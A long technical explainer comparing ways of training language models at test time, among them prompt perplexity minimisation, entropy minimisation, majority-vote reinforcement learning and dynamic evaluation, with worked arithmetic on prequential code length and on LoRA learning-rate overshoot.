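SLOT's results cover models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and TLM's cover 3 to 13 billion. The newest models in either paper are the R1 distillations from January 2025. The layer-wise study by Xu and colleagues adds Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B.

Nobody appears to have published results for prompt-only training on a current frontier model. The methods need access to a model's internals, and outside researchers can usually reach the leading models only through an interface that returns text. Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 through such interfaces, so they left TLM out of those tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 has open weights, however, so a group with enough hardware could try TLM on it.

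## How does it differ from other ways of training at test time?

Every form of test-time training needs something to train on in place of the missing answer. Input perplexity minimisation uses the words of the prompt, while other methods use retrieved text, worked examples or the model's own output. This choice largely determines what the model can learn.

| Training signal | What it needs besides the question | What it can teach |
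|---|---|---|
| The question's own tokens | Nothing | The question's wording, topic and format |
| Similar text | A large searchable collection | Facts and phrasing the model lacks |
| Worked examples | Several solved cases of the same task | The rule that links inputs to answers |
| The model's certainty | Text the model has generated | To commit to what it already favours |
| Agreement among answers | Dozens of sampled answers per question | To give its most common answer at the first attempt |
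| Problems the model writes | Generated problems with solutions | Methods it can already use some of the time |

### From rotated images to retrieved text

Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training for image classifiers in 2020. Before classifying an image, their program rotated it and trained the network to predict the rotation. This needs no human label, because the program sets the rotation. They also proved that a small step on such a task helps the main one when the two gradients have a sufficiently positive inner product, which is essentially the condition TLM relies on. Adjusting a model after seeing the test inputs is an older idea, which Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trace to work on local and transductive learning from the 1990s.

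Language models don't need an invented task like rotation, since next-token prediction works on any text. But a short prompt provides very little text to train on. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, therefore searched the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, for the 50 passages most similar to each test text. They took one training step on each passage, starting with the most similar. This let a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters recover most of the advantage of a model nearly twice its size that was pretrained on the whole Pile.

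Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with 20 passages per text. Bits per byte, a form of NLL, fell to 51% of its original value on computer code and to 68% on proceedings of the European Parliament. Models pre-trained on the Pile benefited less, which suggests that the retrieved text supplies knowledge the other models lacked. Some of the gain on code may come from near-copies of the test text, since programmers often reuse code. Both studies measured how well the models predicted existing text, so they don't show that the models would answer questions better.

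Retrieval also makes the method slow and require a lot of hardware. Zhou and colleagues spread the search over 30 servers with 32 gigabytes of memory each. On an older graphics card, even the smallest GPT-2 model took about 21 seconds to adapt to and score one test text for code, and about 12 minutes for books.

### Worked examples contain answers

Akyürek and colleagues trained on solved examples that came with the task. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two to seven input grids with their correct outputs, and the model must produce the output for a new grid. The example outputs are labels, so a program can hide one, have the model predict it from the remaining examples, and train the model on the correct output. This isn't possible with a bare question, because it doesn't contain the correct answer to any case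 of the task.

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues trained a new LoRA for each ARC puzzle on up to 250 practice puzzles, made by reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids and changing the colours. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on ARC's public validation set. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the score to 61.9%, about the human average. They had first fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles, so these scores don't reflect test-time training alone.

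A smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles when it trained without the rotations, flips and colour changes, and 38% fewer when it trained on each input-output pair separately, without the other examples as context.

The paper also tested including the input grids in the loss, which it compares to earlier unsupervised test-time training, but training on the outputs alone worked best. When a prompt contains solved examples, training on all of its tokens, as input perplexity minimisation does, may therefore make poor use of those examples.

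### Long inputs: storing the text in the weights

Two recent methods use next-token prediction on the prompt for a different purpose: to help the model remember a long text. A standard transformer looks back over every earlier token each time it writes a new one, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits this to a window of about 8,000 tokens. The model takes a training step on roughly every 1,000 tokens it reads, which stores information in its weights before the text leaves the window.

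Ordinary pre-training prepares a model poorly for training at test time. In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed attention, so the model could use only the current token, and trained it on the text as it processed it. An ordinarily pre-trained model predicted only slightly better than one that did no training at test time. They then pre-trained the model to have a low loss after its test-time updates, and it did almost as well as a model with full attention. A 3-billion-parameter version of the complete method matched full attention at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens and was 2.7 times as fast at that length.

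SLOT, TLM and the layer-wise method all start with an ordinary pre-trained model, like the one that gained little in the toy experiment. But they don't need to store the prompt in the weights, because the model can still attend to all of it. For a 60-word maths question, the update has to improve how the model answers, for instance by making it work through the steps.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, deal with prompts that fit in the window but that the model fails to use fully. Their method, TTT-NTP, takes no gradient steps on the prompt's NLL. In selected layers, it changes a weight matrix $W$ so that the activations at each position better predict the layer's hidden state at the next position:

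$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\lVert Y-(W+\Delta W)X\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The columns of $X$ are the activations at successive positions, and each column of $Y$ is a learned projection of the hidden state one position later. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large changes to $W$. This problem has an exact solution, so the program computes $\Delta W$ directly. It then generates the answer and restores $W$.

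TTT-NTP raised the average scores of four models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that require a model to find and use information in long texts. On questions about real documents, it added 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for a Mistral model. TTT-NTP first needs extra pre-training, in which the model learns to use these changes. Ouyang and colleagues found little overall change on general knowledge and common-sense tests, as expected if the benefit comes from better use of long texts.

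### Training on the model's own certainty

Entropy minimisation uses the model's output as its training signal. If the model gives token $v$ a probability of $q_v$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H(q)=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues popularised minimising entropy at test time in 2020 with Tent, a method for image classifiers. Tent adjusts a small set of parameters in the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions on the test images.

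Suppose a language model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One plain gradient step of size 1 on the logits to minimise entropy changes these to 0.561, 0.270 and 0.169. Token 1 gains because it was already the most likely, whether or not it is correct. When a model trains on its prompt, the actual text determines which tokens gain. Entropy minimisation doesn't use the text as a target, so a model that wrote the same token with complete certainty every time would achieve the lowest possible loss.

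Hu and colleagues used Tent as a baseline for TLM. On geography questions, Tent lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's ROUGE-Lsum from 0.2450 to 0.0778, whereas TLM improved the score. Zheng and colleagues followed the same approach for their Tent baseline and updated the model on the entropy of the last 80 tokens it had generated.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, found a similar collapse in an agent that operates websites by looking at the screen. They trained a LoRA to lower the entropy of the agent's responses, updating it once after every task and never resetting it. The agent attempted the same 137 VisualWebArena tasks three times, in a different order each time. The frozen agent averaged 61 successes in total, while the three adapted runs had 23, 36 and 34. By the last round, the adapted agents were ending between 76 and 117 tasks at the first step, usually by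 giving an answer or claiming to have finished.

On another set of tasks, WebArena, the adapted agents had 66, 58 and 70 successes, compared with an average of 65 for the frozen agent. Entropy fell by a similar amount on both sets, so the drop did not predict the collapse.

### Where entropy minimisation works

In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) report one of the largest improvements. They placed 20 trainable vectors, which the model processes like extra words, in front of every prompt and trained them to lower the entropy of the model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4%. The same vectors raised its score on AMC23 from 42.5% to 62.5% without further training, so they must have done more than fit the MATH500 questions.

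The gain depended heavily on training across many questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, vectors trained on the whole test set raised the MATH500 score from 39.4% to 68.4%, but separate vectors for each question raised it only to 43.4%. Kang and colleagues conclude that their vectors beat SLOT even when trained on one question at a time, but the gains they list for SLOT are identical to those in the original SLOT paper. SLOT also reached 43.4% when Gu and colleagues reran it, so the advantage on this test may not be real.

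Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH500 fell slightly, from 50.6% to 49.4%. At the learning rate that worked for Qwen, the Llama model's entropy collapsed within a few steps, so Kang and colleagues used a rate 200 times lower. The vectors may have changed too little at that rate to help.

They also tested Qwen3-4B in its "thinking" mode. Adaptation raised its score from 51.8% to 60.2% on MATH500 and from 56.67% to 60.00% on AIME24. The unadapted model did better on AIME24 even though that benchmark is much harder, probably because they allowed 20,480 tokens per answer on AIME24 but only about 3,072 on MATH500. The lower limit would cut many answers short, so some of the MATH500 gain could come from more concise reasoning.

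In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues used low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched or outperformed versions trained with 60,000 labelled examples. They trained the model ahead of time rather than quickly updating it on one prompt, but the result shows that a model's certainty can be a useful signal.

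Speech recognition provides evidence closer to adapt-and-reset. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, point out that lowering the entropy of generated text involves two effects. If $y$ is a sampled text and $\hat H(y)$ is the sum of the entropies at its tokens, the full gradient is

$$\nabla H=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla\log P(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla\hat H(y)\big]$$

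In gradient descent, the first term of this gradient makes the model less likely to write texts in which it was uncertain, and the second makes it more certain at each point in the texts it wrote. Many earlier methods used only the second term.

Huang and colleagues tested this on noisy recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and reset it after each recording. The average word error rate was 22.5% without adaptation, 21.9% with only the second term and 20.8% with both. It fell to 19.2% when they trained on the most probable transcriptions instead of random samples.

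In *SLM-TTA* (2025), entropy minimisation lowered the word error rate of a speech-based language model from 5.83% to 4.99% in its best setting. That setting trained only on tokens the model was already fairly sure about. Entropy minimisation outperformed training on the model's own transcriptions in nearly all comparisons.

### What could explain the mixed results

Greater certainty helps most when the model's preferred output is usually right. The speech model with a 5.83% error rate had most words right from the start. The website agent succeeded at only 15% of VisualWebArena tasks and collapsed there, but it did not collapse on WebArena, where its success rate was only slightly higher, at 20%. The difference may be due to how often the frozen agent already gave up at the first step, which was in about a quarter of VisualWebArena tasks but only about 5% of WebArena tasks.

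Resetting also keeps one bad update from affecting later inputs. Xu and colleagues warn that simple entropy minimisation can make a model increasingly overconfident. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing the original weights protects against this, but the website agent's weights were frozen too, and Llama's entropy collapsed even when only the added vectors were trained.

For the large gains on maths, the answer format or the opening words may matter more than certainty itself. In the three-token example, the step raises the leading token's logit the most, so that token stays in the lead, and the same is true for any prediction. Adjusting each prediction separately would therefore never change an answer when the model always picks its most probable token, as it did in Kang and colleagues' tests. The improvement must come from parameters that affect many predictions at once. Making the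 model more certain at one point can then change which token it picks at another, and an early change can alter the whole solution.

Tent doesn't always collapse on language models. Song and colleagues ran it on six models and seven maths benchmarks, and the average score fell by only 0.2 points. TLM raised the average by 0.8 points, but partly because the average gives equal weight to benchmarks of different sizes. For example, TLM raised Qwen3-8B's average from 24.66% to 26.28%, although the model answered about 30 fewer questions correctly in total. It solved a few more problems on three small benchmarks but lost more on the large ones.

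### Combining input perplexity with output entropy

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *You only need 4 extra tokens*, combine both signals in a method called SyTTA. It is meant for fields such as finance, medicine and agriculture, where expert-labelled data is expensive. In simplified form, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{NLL}(x)+\lambda H(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is text the model generates and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. The first term makes a complete collapse less likely, because a model that always predicts the same token would be very bad at predicting the prompt. It gives less protection against a stock answer, since a model could predict every question well and still respond to all of them in the same way.

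Judging a method that combines input perplexity with an entropy term requires an ablation that trains on each term alone, with the same number of steps and a suitable learning rate. In TLM's offline test, minimising input perplexity alone nearly doubled Llama3-8B-Instruct's word-overlap score on medical questions, so a combined method could do well on similar data even if the entropy term contributed nothing.

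### Learning from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards agreement between complete answers. The model answers each question many times, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of +1, and the others receive −1. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, applied this to a frozen model with one trainable vector added to each layer, about 100,000 parameters in all. They trained on the MATH-500 test questions without the correct answers, sampling 32 to 64 answers per question. The table compares their results with those of other training methods and with a vote without training.

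| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, one answer | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Added vectors, trained on votes | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Added vectors, trained on correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| All weights, trained on votes | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| All weights, trained on correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, voting without any training achieves most of the improvement. Training still has a practical advantage, because the adapted model then needs to generate only one answer per question. The vectors also raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other maths problems, so the model had not simply memorised the winning answers.

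A vote is a good substitute for the correct answer only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. If it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Vakada and colleagues may have found an example when they applied the method to questions about images. After training, the model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a picture.

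Part of the improvement on a test about diagrams came from the grader being able to read more of the answers. On an audio test, questions about counting speech sounds accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gain. Accuracy rose by 15.1 points on those questions and by 1.4 on the rest.

### Training on problems the model writes

In QueST, the method of Song and colleagues, the model writes five problems similar to the question it is given, along with their solutions. It trains a LoRA on them for 10 steps (40 on the hardest tests) and then answers the original question. In their comparison with Tent and TLM, QueST raised the average score by 6.4 points.

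On MATH500, much of the benefit came from the generated problems rather than the weight update. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 53.4% without adaptation and 66.6% with the generated problems but no LoRA training, presumably because the problems were in the prompt. Training the LoRA raised the score to 68.6%, or ten more correct answers out of 500.

QueST also raised the same model's score on GPQA Diamond from 22.2% to 47.0%. The first figure is below chance, so the grader probably couldn't read some of the original answers. Showing the model solved examples or training it on them could fix that without improving its knowledge of science.

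The method doesn't check the generated solutions, which can be wrong. Song and colleagues warn that an ambiguous question or one with a false premise can produce misleading examples. Even their published example of a corrected answer contains a mistake. The problem defines $f(i,j)$ recursively and asks for $f(2015,2)$. The adapted model claims that for every $i$ the function has the form $aj+b$ modulo 5, and gets the correct answer, 1. But for $i=3$ and $j$ from 0 to 4, the values are 0, 3, 4, 1 and 0, which don't fit that form.

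## How does it relate to prequential evaluation?

Training on a prompt usually lowers the prompt's perplexity, but the drop is weak evidence of how well the model predicts, because the model has already trained on the text it is predicting. Prequential evaluation avoids this problem. The model predicts the next piece of data, and the evaluator scores the prediction before the model may learn from that piece.

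The statistician Philip Dawid coined the term "prequential" in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle is to judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it made and the outcomes that followed, not by forecasts it could have made with hindsight.

### Why learning costs bits

For a text of $T$ tokens, the prequential code length is

$$L_{\text{preq}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta_{t-1})$$

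where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the model's parameters after training on nothing later than token $t-1$. This is the familiar NLL, summed instead of averaged and measured in bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. When the idea is applied to text, both start with the same model and training program. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, Alice can send that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob decodes it and trains on it exactly as Alice did, which gives him the model he needs to decode the next one. Bob ends up with both the text and the trained model without Alice sending any parameters.

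The early tokens take more bits to encode because the model has not yet learned from the text. Yang and colleagues compare the total code length with the length the same data would have if the final model had been used from the start. They call the difference the regret, and interpret it as the extra bits needed to learn the model along with the data. In their experiments on two sets of labelled images, the regret closely tracked the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher.

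A frozen model's ordinary perplexity is already a prequential score, since the model predicts each token from the earlier ones and its weights never change. In the earlier example, "I like Jackie Chan" took 11.98 nats, or 17.3 bits, to encode. Raising the probability of "Jackie" from 0.0025 to 0.04 cut this to 13.3 bits. But Alice can't use that update to send Bob a shorter message, because Bob would need the word "Jackie" to make the same update, and he hasn't received it yet.

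Another way to account for learning is to count the model's description length separately. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add the length of the model's description to the length of the data encoded using that model. The model's description length is fixed, while the encoded data gets longer as more data is added, so a complex model is worthwhile only when there is enough data for its better compression to offset its longer description. They use prequential coding to estimate the model's description length.

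The same arithmetic may explain why a short prompt is hard to learn from. If an adaptation takes 50 bits to learn and then saves 0.2 bits per token, it breaks even after 250 tokens, which is longer than many maths questions.

### Learning from a random string

Random data shows how much the order of scoring and training matters. If a fair coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 needs one bit per toss, or ten in total.

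If the model instead learns the frequency of heads by training on all ten tosses until it fits them as well as it can, it gives heads a probability of 0.7. Encoding the same ten tosses then takes 8.81 bits. The perplexity has fallen from 2 to 1.84, although the next toss is no more predictable than before.

For the prequential version, let the model predict heads with probability

$$\frac{\text{heads so far}+1}{\text{tosses so far}+2}$$

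Suppose a predictor learns from the flips of a fair coin. It starts by giving heads a probability of one half. After one head it raises that to two thirds, so its loss on the next flip is 0.58 bits for a head and 1.58 bits for a tail. Both are equally likely, so its average loss is 1.08 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would have had without learning.

| | These ten tosses (bits) | Average over all sequences of ten (bits) |
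|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Train on all ten, then score them | 8.81 | 9.23 |
| Score each toss, then train on it | 10.37 | 10.75 |

Even with seven heads, the prequential learner does worse than the fixed model. Its regret relative to the model fitted to all ten tosses is about 1.6 bits.

This result doesn't depend on the learning rule. Suppose each token is equally likely to be any of $V$ possibilities, whatever came before. If a model has seen only the earlier tokens and predicts the probabilities $q_v$, its expected cost for the next token is

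$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log_2 q_v\;\ge\;\log_2 V$$

with equality only when all the $q_v$ are the same. A learner can be lucky on one string, but no method can beat $\log_2 V$ bits per token on average. Training on the whole string first has no such limit. SLOT's constant shift could only fit how often each token occurs, but a LoRA with enough steps could also memorise their order and bring the perplexity close to 1.

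Real language models complicate this slightly because they don't start by giving every digit equal probability. Given a string of random digits, a model might assign too much probability to digits that would form a date or a phone number, and so have a loss of 4 bits per digit when equal probabilities would give 3.32. Training on the first half could bring its predictions closer to equal probabilities, which would lower the loss on the second half. The prequential score can therefore improve on random data if the model's initial predictions were poor, though on average it can't go below 3.32 bits per digit.

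### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation is a language modelling method that trains on test text in prequential order. Mikolov and colleagues introduced it under that name for neural language models in 2010. Their model took one gradient step after every word it predicted.

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, divided the test text into segments of five words, or of 20 characters for models that predict characters. The model scores the first segment with its original parameters $\theta_g$, takes one step on that segment, scores the second segment with the updated parameters, and so on. In its simplest form, their update is

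$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(s_i)+\lambda(\theta_g-\theta_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is the segment just scored. The last term pulls the parameters back towards their original values, so the influence of old segments fades. It works like a gradual version of the reset in adapt-and-reset. Krause and colleagues point out that the model only ever conditions on text it has already predicted, so the result is a valid log probability for the whole sequence.

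They tested recurrent networks, which were the standard architecture before the transformer. Lower scores are better in both units.

| Test text | Fixed parameters | Dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) | perplexity 57.7 | perplexity 51.1 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | perplexity 66.1 | perplexity 44.3 |
| Hutter Prize (Wikipedia with markup) | 1.24 bits per character | 1.08 bits per character |
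| text8 (plain Wikipedia text) | 1.27 bits per character | 1.19 bits per character |

These gains show that the models learned something that helped them predict text they had not yet seen. Krause and colleagues attribute the large improvement on WikiText-2 to patterns that recur across neighbouring articles, which the dataset leaves in their original order. On the Hutter Prize text, they kept most of the benefit when they trained only a small added matrix of 250,000 parameters, an early kind of adapter, and reached 1.13 bits per character.

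In 2024, Rannen-Triki and colleagues applied dynamic evaluation to large transformer models in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*. They treated the changing weights as a form of memory that extends the model's context.

Input perplexity minimisation uses the same loss as prequential evaluation but orders scoring and training differently. On a 200-token prompt, dynamic evaluation with 20-token segments would produce ten scores, each from a model that had trained only on earlier segments. SLOT and the layer-wise method take several training steps on all 200 tokens. After the first step, every token has influenced the parameters that predict every other token, including the ones before it. Only the loss computed before the first update is a prequential score.

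A prequential learner can take any number of steps between one segment and the next, provided it trains only on segments it has already scored.

### How Parameter Golf drew the line

Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, needed rules on which kinds of training on evaluation text were fair. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100 graphics cards to train a language model, and the weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits per byte the model used to encode a fixed set of web text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out in *Parameter Golf* that dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

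The rules allowed test-time training on the evaluation text, but only on tokens the program had already scored. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights an entry that scored a chunk of a document, trained a LoRA on it, and moved on to the next chunk. It reset the LoRA at the start of each new document. The organisers considered this valid, though they say such entries needed careful review. (Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe even the "score-first" entries as updating the model before scoring, which contradicts both the name and OpenAI's description.)

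Other contestants' versions of SLOT broke this order. canivel (2026) reported in *Record* 0.6951 bits per byte with SLOT and 1.1316 without. For each window of text, the program took 64 optimisation steps on the tokens it was about to score, then scored them. Another contestant inspected the code and objected that the improvement came from fitting the scored tokens. The run also used a single random seed and took 825 seconds to evaluate, over the 600-second limit.

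Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes a similar entry that reached 0.7406 with 48 steps. It fitted 1,536 numbers to the 96 new tokens in each window, which are roughly 230 bytes of text at about 2.4 bytes per token. SLOT saved fewer than 100 bits on those tokens. If Alice had to send Bob the 1,536 numbers at even a tenth of a bit each, they would take about 154 bits, which is more than SLOT saved.

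Maio also reports that another contestant tested for this kind of leak by changing one of the tokens to be scored and checking whether the predictions at other positions changed. In a prequential score, changing a token can affect the predictions after it but never the ones before it.

None of these very low scores counted, since the best verified score by the deadline was 1.058. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected leakage.

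Valid test-time training was popular, but its benefit in the contest is hard to measure. Across 1,430 entries, those with a score-first method averaged 0.143 bits per byte better than those without, but later entries were also better in many other ways. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the 429 entries scoring below 1.10 bits per byte, the two most common kinds of test-time training were associated with slightly worse scores. These entries also differed in many other respects, so the correlation doesn't show that the training did harm.

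### A prequential test for one prompt

The same idea can serve as a check on a single prompt. One can split the prompt into a first part $a$ and a remainder $b$, train the adapter on $a$ only, and measure the NLL of $b$ given $a$ after each step. One then stops training when this NLL starts to rise. The figures below are invented.

| Steps on $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of $a$ | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.62 | 2.47 | 2.34 |
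| NLL of $b$ given $a$ | 3.10 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.06 | 3.15 |

The first row keeps improving, while the second is best after two steps. From the third step on, the adapter is mostly learning details of $a$ that don't carry over to the rest of the prompt. (Choosing the best of five scores makes 3.02 slightly optimistic. A strict prequential score would require fixing the number of steps before looking at $b$.)

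The test is noisy on short prompts. If $b$ has 40 tokens and the change in NLL has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens, the average change has a standard error of 0.08, which is as large as the improvement in the table. Where the prompt is split also matters, because many prompts begin with stock instructions and end with the question. Training on the instructions might not help predict the question, even if training on a longer passage of the user's own text would.

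No published study of SLOT, TLM or the layer-wise method appears to have used this test. Maio's contest entries came closest. After the dispute over SLOT, Maio tried a version that trained only on the earlier part of each window and then scored the new tokens. It reached 1.1775 bits per byte, compared with 1.1602 without SLOT. Lower is better, so the update made predictions slightly worse, although Maio calls the difference an improvement of 0.017. Another contestant reported a gain from a context-only version with a different optimiser. Both contestants used far smaller models and many more steps than the SLOT paper did.

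Even a reliable result on $b$ would not show whether the answer improves, because $b$ is still part of the prompt. Krause and colleagues note that dynamic evaluation depends on observing each element after predicting it, so it doesn't apply directly to general supervised tasks. The same problem arises with an ordinary prompt, because the model never sees the correct answer.

A prompt with solved examples allows a more relevant test. The program can train on all the examples except the last, then score how well the model predicts the last one's answer from its question. This tests prediction of a real answer, though not the answer to the user's question.

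### Answering questions the model has already trained on

The objection that ruled out the SLOT entries in Parameter Golf does not apply to accuracy on the final answer. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, Bob has all the inputs from the start and Alice sends only the labels. If the input is a prompt and the label is its answer, Bob can train an adapter on the prompt and use it to decode the answer. SLOT's accuracy figures follow this order, since the adaptation uses the prompt and the score is based on what the model writes afterwards.

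Offline TLM satisfies it too. Bob could train on all 5,000 questions before decoding the first answer, because the training uses no reference answers. But all the questions must be available at the start. The online experiment by Hu and colleagues, with one update per 100 questions, removes that requirement. The table gives the ROUGE-Lsum scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct in all four fields.

| Field | Unadapted | Offline | Online | Online gain as a share of offline gain |
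|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.3212 | 0.2787 | 44% |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.1319 | 0.1579 | 154% |
| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.2372 | 0.1340 | 7% |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.3242 | 0.2455 | 14% |

Online adaptation beat the unadapted model in every field, so training on earlier questions helped with later ones. In medicine and finance, however, it lost most of the gain seen with offline adaptation.

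The order of events probably explains only part of that loss. If the adapter had reached its full offline strength after the first 100 questions, the online run would have kept about 98% of the gain. If its strength had grown steadily with the number of questions, the run would have kept about half. Geography kept close to half, but medicine and finance kept far less. The online run made at most 50 updates, compared with 4,772 offline, so the adapter may not have had time to learn.

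Agriculture is harder to explain. The offline training ran longer, perhaps too long, but the scores on this dataset are also unstable. When Hu and colleagues repeated the offline run with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits, the agriculture score rose to 0.1533, while the other three fields stayed within 0.015 of their earlier scores. Compression should not improve the agriculture score, yet the rise was almost as large as the gap between the online and offline scores.

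A cleaner experiment would train on half of the questions in a field and test on both halves, with the same number of updates throughout. If the model scored equally well on both, the adapter would have learned something about the field in general. If it scored higher on the half it had trained on, seeing those questions would have mattered.

Offline adaptation suits jobs where all the inputs exist before anyone needs an answer. A hospital with 5,000 archived letters to summarise could train on all of them overnight and produce the summaries in the morning. A term in one letter may help the model with another, which is welcome here, and an offline score is a fair estimate of how well the approach would work.

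The same score is misleading for a live service, which can't make the first patient wait for another 4,999 questions to arrive. The service would perform more like the online run, in which an unadapted model gives the first 100 answers. Offline scores are also hard to compare with those of SLOT or ordinary prompting, which treat each question separately.

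## Why can a few more steps ruin the output?

In the layer-wise study, Xu and colleagues trained a fresh LoRA adapter on each prompt for up to five steps, using 300 test prompts for each pairing of model and dataset.

The table gives the average answer NLL on AdaptEval for the two largest models tested, where lower is better. "Fixed" means a learning rate of 0.05 for every layer and step. In the other columns, a second network chooses the rate, either once per step or separately for each layer at each step.

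| Steps | Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | Llama, per step | Llama, per layer and step | Qwen3-32B, fixed | Qwen, per step | Qwen, per layer and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2114 | 2.2114 | 2.2114 | 2.1805 | 2.1805 | 2.1805 |
| 1 | 2.1907 | 2.1665 | 1.6598 | 2.1809 | 2.1303 | 2.1107 |
| 2 | 5.8488 | 2.1399 | 1.6692 | 2.1784 | 2.0892 | 1.9168 |
| 3 | 9.6803 | 2.1850 | 1.6790 | 2.1757 | 2.0842 | 1.8777 |
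| 4 | 11.5891 | 2.1997 | 1.6741 | 2.1725 | 2.0829 | 1.8739 |
| 5 | 11.4970 | 2.2657 | 1.7048 | 2.1682 | 2.0925 | 1.8889 |

At the fixed rate, the first step helped the Llama model slightly, but the second severely damaged it. An NLL of 11.50 means the model gave a typical answer token a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would score 11.76, which is hardly worse. The generated text's ROUGE-Lsum also fell from 0.2327 to 0.0029 after five steps.

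The average of 5.85 after two steps is harder to interpret, because every answer may have become moderately less probable, or about 40% of them may have collapsed completely while the rest stayed intact.

Qwen3-32B barely changed at the same rate. Five steps lowered its NLL by 0.012 and raised ROUGE-Lsum from 0.0987 to 0.1004.

### Overfitting or overshooting

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the small amount of data. The gradient from a single prompt is noisy, and features peculiar to that prompt easily dominate it. A low learning rate changes almost nothing in five steps, while a high one amplifies those features and makes the answer worse.

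This describes overfitting, in which the prompt becomes more probable and the answer less so. But a model that had only memorised its prompt should still assign common words a higher probability than random ones. An NLL close to that of random guessing therefore suggests that the steps overshot and damaged the model's ability to predict any text.

The prompt's NLL would distinguish overfitting from overshooting, because it falls when the model overfits the prompt and rises when the steps overshoot. A program could compute it after every step without any label, and undo any step that raised it. The published results include only the answer's NLL.

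LoRA's structure may explain why the damage began at the second step. In a simplified example, LoRA changes a single weight by $w=4ba$, where 4 is the usual scaling factor at the paper's settings. As in the paper, $b$ starts at zero, $a$ is about 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05. The loss is $\tfrac{c}{2}(w-1)^2$, so the ideal change is 1. The table shows $w$ for a steep loss and a shallow one.

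| | Steep ($c=100$) | Shallow ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| After step 2 | 6.34 | 0.0002 |
| After step 3 | about 65,000 | 0.0003 |

As in the full LoRA update, $a$ does not move in the first step, and $b$ moves only a little because $a$ is small. Once $b$ is no longer zero, $a$ can grow too, and each makes the other's next gradient larger. With the steep loss, the first step covers less than 1% of the distance and the second overshoots badly. With the shallow loss, five steps cover only 0.06%.

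Llama-3.3-70B behaved like the steep case and Qwen3-32B like the shallow one. Without measurements of the two models' gradients this is only a plausible mechanism, but it shows how one learning rate can be far too high for one model and far too low for another. (SLOT's optimiser limits how far each coordinate can move per step, so SLOT cannot run away in this manner.)

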